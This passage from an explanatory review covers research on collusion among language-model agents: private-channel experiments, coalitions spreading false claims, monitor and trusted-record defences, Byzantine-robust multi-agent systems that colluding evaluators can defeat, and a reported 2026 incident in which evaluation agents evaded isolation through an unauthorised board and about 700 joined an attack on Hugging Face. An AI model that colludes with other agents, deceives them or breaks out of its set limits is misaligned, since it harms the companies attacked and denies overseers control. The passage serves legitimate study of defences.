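In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They ran the test with 19 models, using ten random versions of the task for each, and compared the results with runs that had only the public channel. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

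| Effect of adding the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of the conversation | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The channel changed what the agents wrote, but the study doesn't show that it generally helped them. Nakamura and colleagues write that most models showed a propensity to collude. The coalition's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce nine or ten. The change in the conversations was also modest. On one of the rating scales, even a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work.

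There is some evidence that individual models do benefit. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task, and its pairs gained an advantage of 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the agents' plans became more explicit, but their actions didn't always match. The paper calls this "collusion on paper". Kimi K2 agents discussed how to favour each other but gained little, even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else, which suggests that they passed up better options. Models whose conversations looked more collusive didn't gain a larger advantage, so reading the messages was a poor way to tell which coalitions succeeded.

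The theorems protect against coalitions that plan perfectly. These pairs planned far less well, but a designer can't rely on that. The tasks lasted only one step, so the agents couldn't learn from failure, and most teams ran on a single model. Nakamura and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

Which agents collude can matter as much as how many do. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies. Coalitions told to cause as much damage as possible raised the group's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 when they included this agent, and to between 0.07 and 0.20 when they consisted of department agents, on a scale where 1 is the worst result. A threshold based only on the number of colluders therefore has to be set for the more harmful coalition.

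Two defences worked in small tests. In one, a monitor read the private channel of a pair of agents instructed to collude and publicly posted any coordination it found. This reduced the pair's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. In the other, coalition members spread a false claim that an agent was unavailable for meetings. Agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when everyone could see a reliable record of that agent's calendar. The first defence needs access to the coalition's messages and the second needs a trusted record, neither of which cheap talk provides.

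### Does an honest majority protect the group?

Several systems for language-model agents assume, as many cheap-talk protocols do, that fewer than half the agents misbehave. These systems have an easier task than a mediator because they produce one public answer and don't have to keep recommendations private.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, seven agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over six rounds. Each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to three that score lower than its own. The design relies on no agent having more than three unreliable neighbours, so if every agent can talk to every other, up to three of the seven can be unreliable.

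Most of the tests had one adversary and two honest agents that ran a weaker model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger agents' accuracy rose slightly. The most demanding test used three adversaries and four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on competition mathematics problems. Working alone, all four solved every problem. After the discussion, they were right 93% of the time, so the discussion prevented most of the harm but still left them slightly less accurate than if they hadn't talked.

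An earlier method, which relies on the confidence each agent claims for its own answer, did far worse. In the same test, the four strong agents fell from 100% to 10% because the adversaries always claimed to be certain. Letting the receiver judge each answer avoids this problem if the receiver can recognise a good one. The guarantee is only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent, so an agent can still keep a persuasive wrong answer. The adversaries in these tests repeated answers from a weaker model and didn't adapt their arguments to what the other agents believed.

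In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) divide the agents into workers, who answer a question, and evaluators, who score the answers on five criteria. Their system, DecentLLMs, assumes an honest majority in each group, digital signatures, and messages that arrive within a known time. It combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, and picks the answer with the highest result.

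On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated systems in which agents vote on one leader's proposal. Jo and Park then tested collusion on a single question by having dishonest evaluators give full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer when six of the 14 evaluators were dishonest, but it chose the bad one when seven of 15 were.

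Seven out of 15 is still a minority. It equals the limit that Jo and Park's paper gives for the geometric median, (n − 1)/2 rounded down, although they describe it as beyond the method's limit. An honest majority wasn't enough because the honest evaluators disagreed with one another, which gave the colluders more influence.

A simpler rule, taking the ordinary median of the total scores, would have rejected the bad answer here. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer total scores from 66 to 100 and the bad answer from 0 to 39. Adding seven zeros to the best answer's scores gives a median of 66, and adding seven full marks to the bad answer's scores gives a median of 39.

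| System | Deviators the design allows | Most deviators tested | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs* | 3 among any agent's neighbours | 3 of 7 agents | 93% correct, compared with 100% alone |
| Jo and Park | Fewer than half of each group | 7 of 15 evaluators | Wrong on the only question tested |

Neither system can replace a mediator in a game like Chicken, because agents that can judge an answer to a mathematics problem still can't judge whether "yield" was the right card to draw. They would have to verify the draw itself, as the secret-sharing protocols do.

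### When most of the agents joined in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

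The agents acted together against the limits that OpenAI had set, a kind of collusion that the cheap-talk theorems don't cover. The incident doesn't show that a coalition-resistant protocol failed, because none was in use.

The incident bears on two of the theorems' assumptions. Abraham and colleagues limit the size of coalitions partly because large ones are hard to coordinate. A group of 1,200 can withstand at most 399 colluders without further assumptions, or 599 with a punishment strategy, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. They also assume that coalition members can talk privately even when the game provides no channel. This looks well founded, since the agents communicated even though OpenAI had intended them to have no contact at all.

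The agents also may not have been independent. According to Zeng and Rudzicz, OpenAI's report attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. If most of the agents ran that model, a designer who counted model families instead of individual agents would have treated them as a single player. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out are weak evidence of restraint, because some may never have learned of the plan. In Google DeepMind's mathematics swarm, most of the agents that didn't cheat had not noticed the opportunity.
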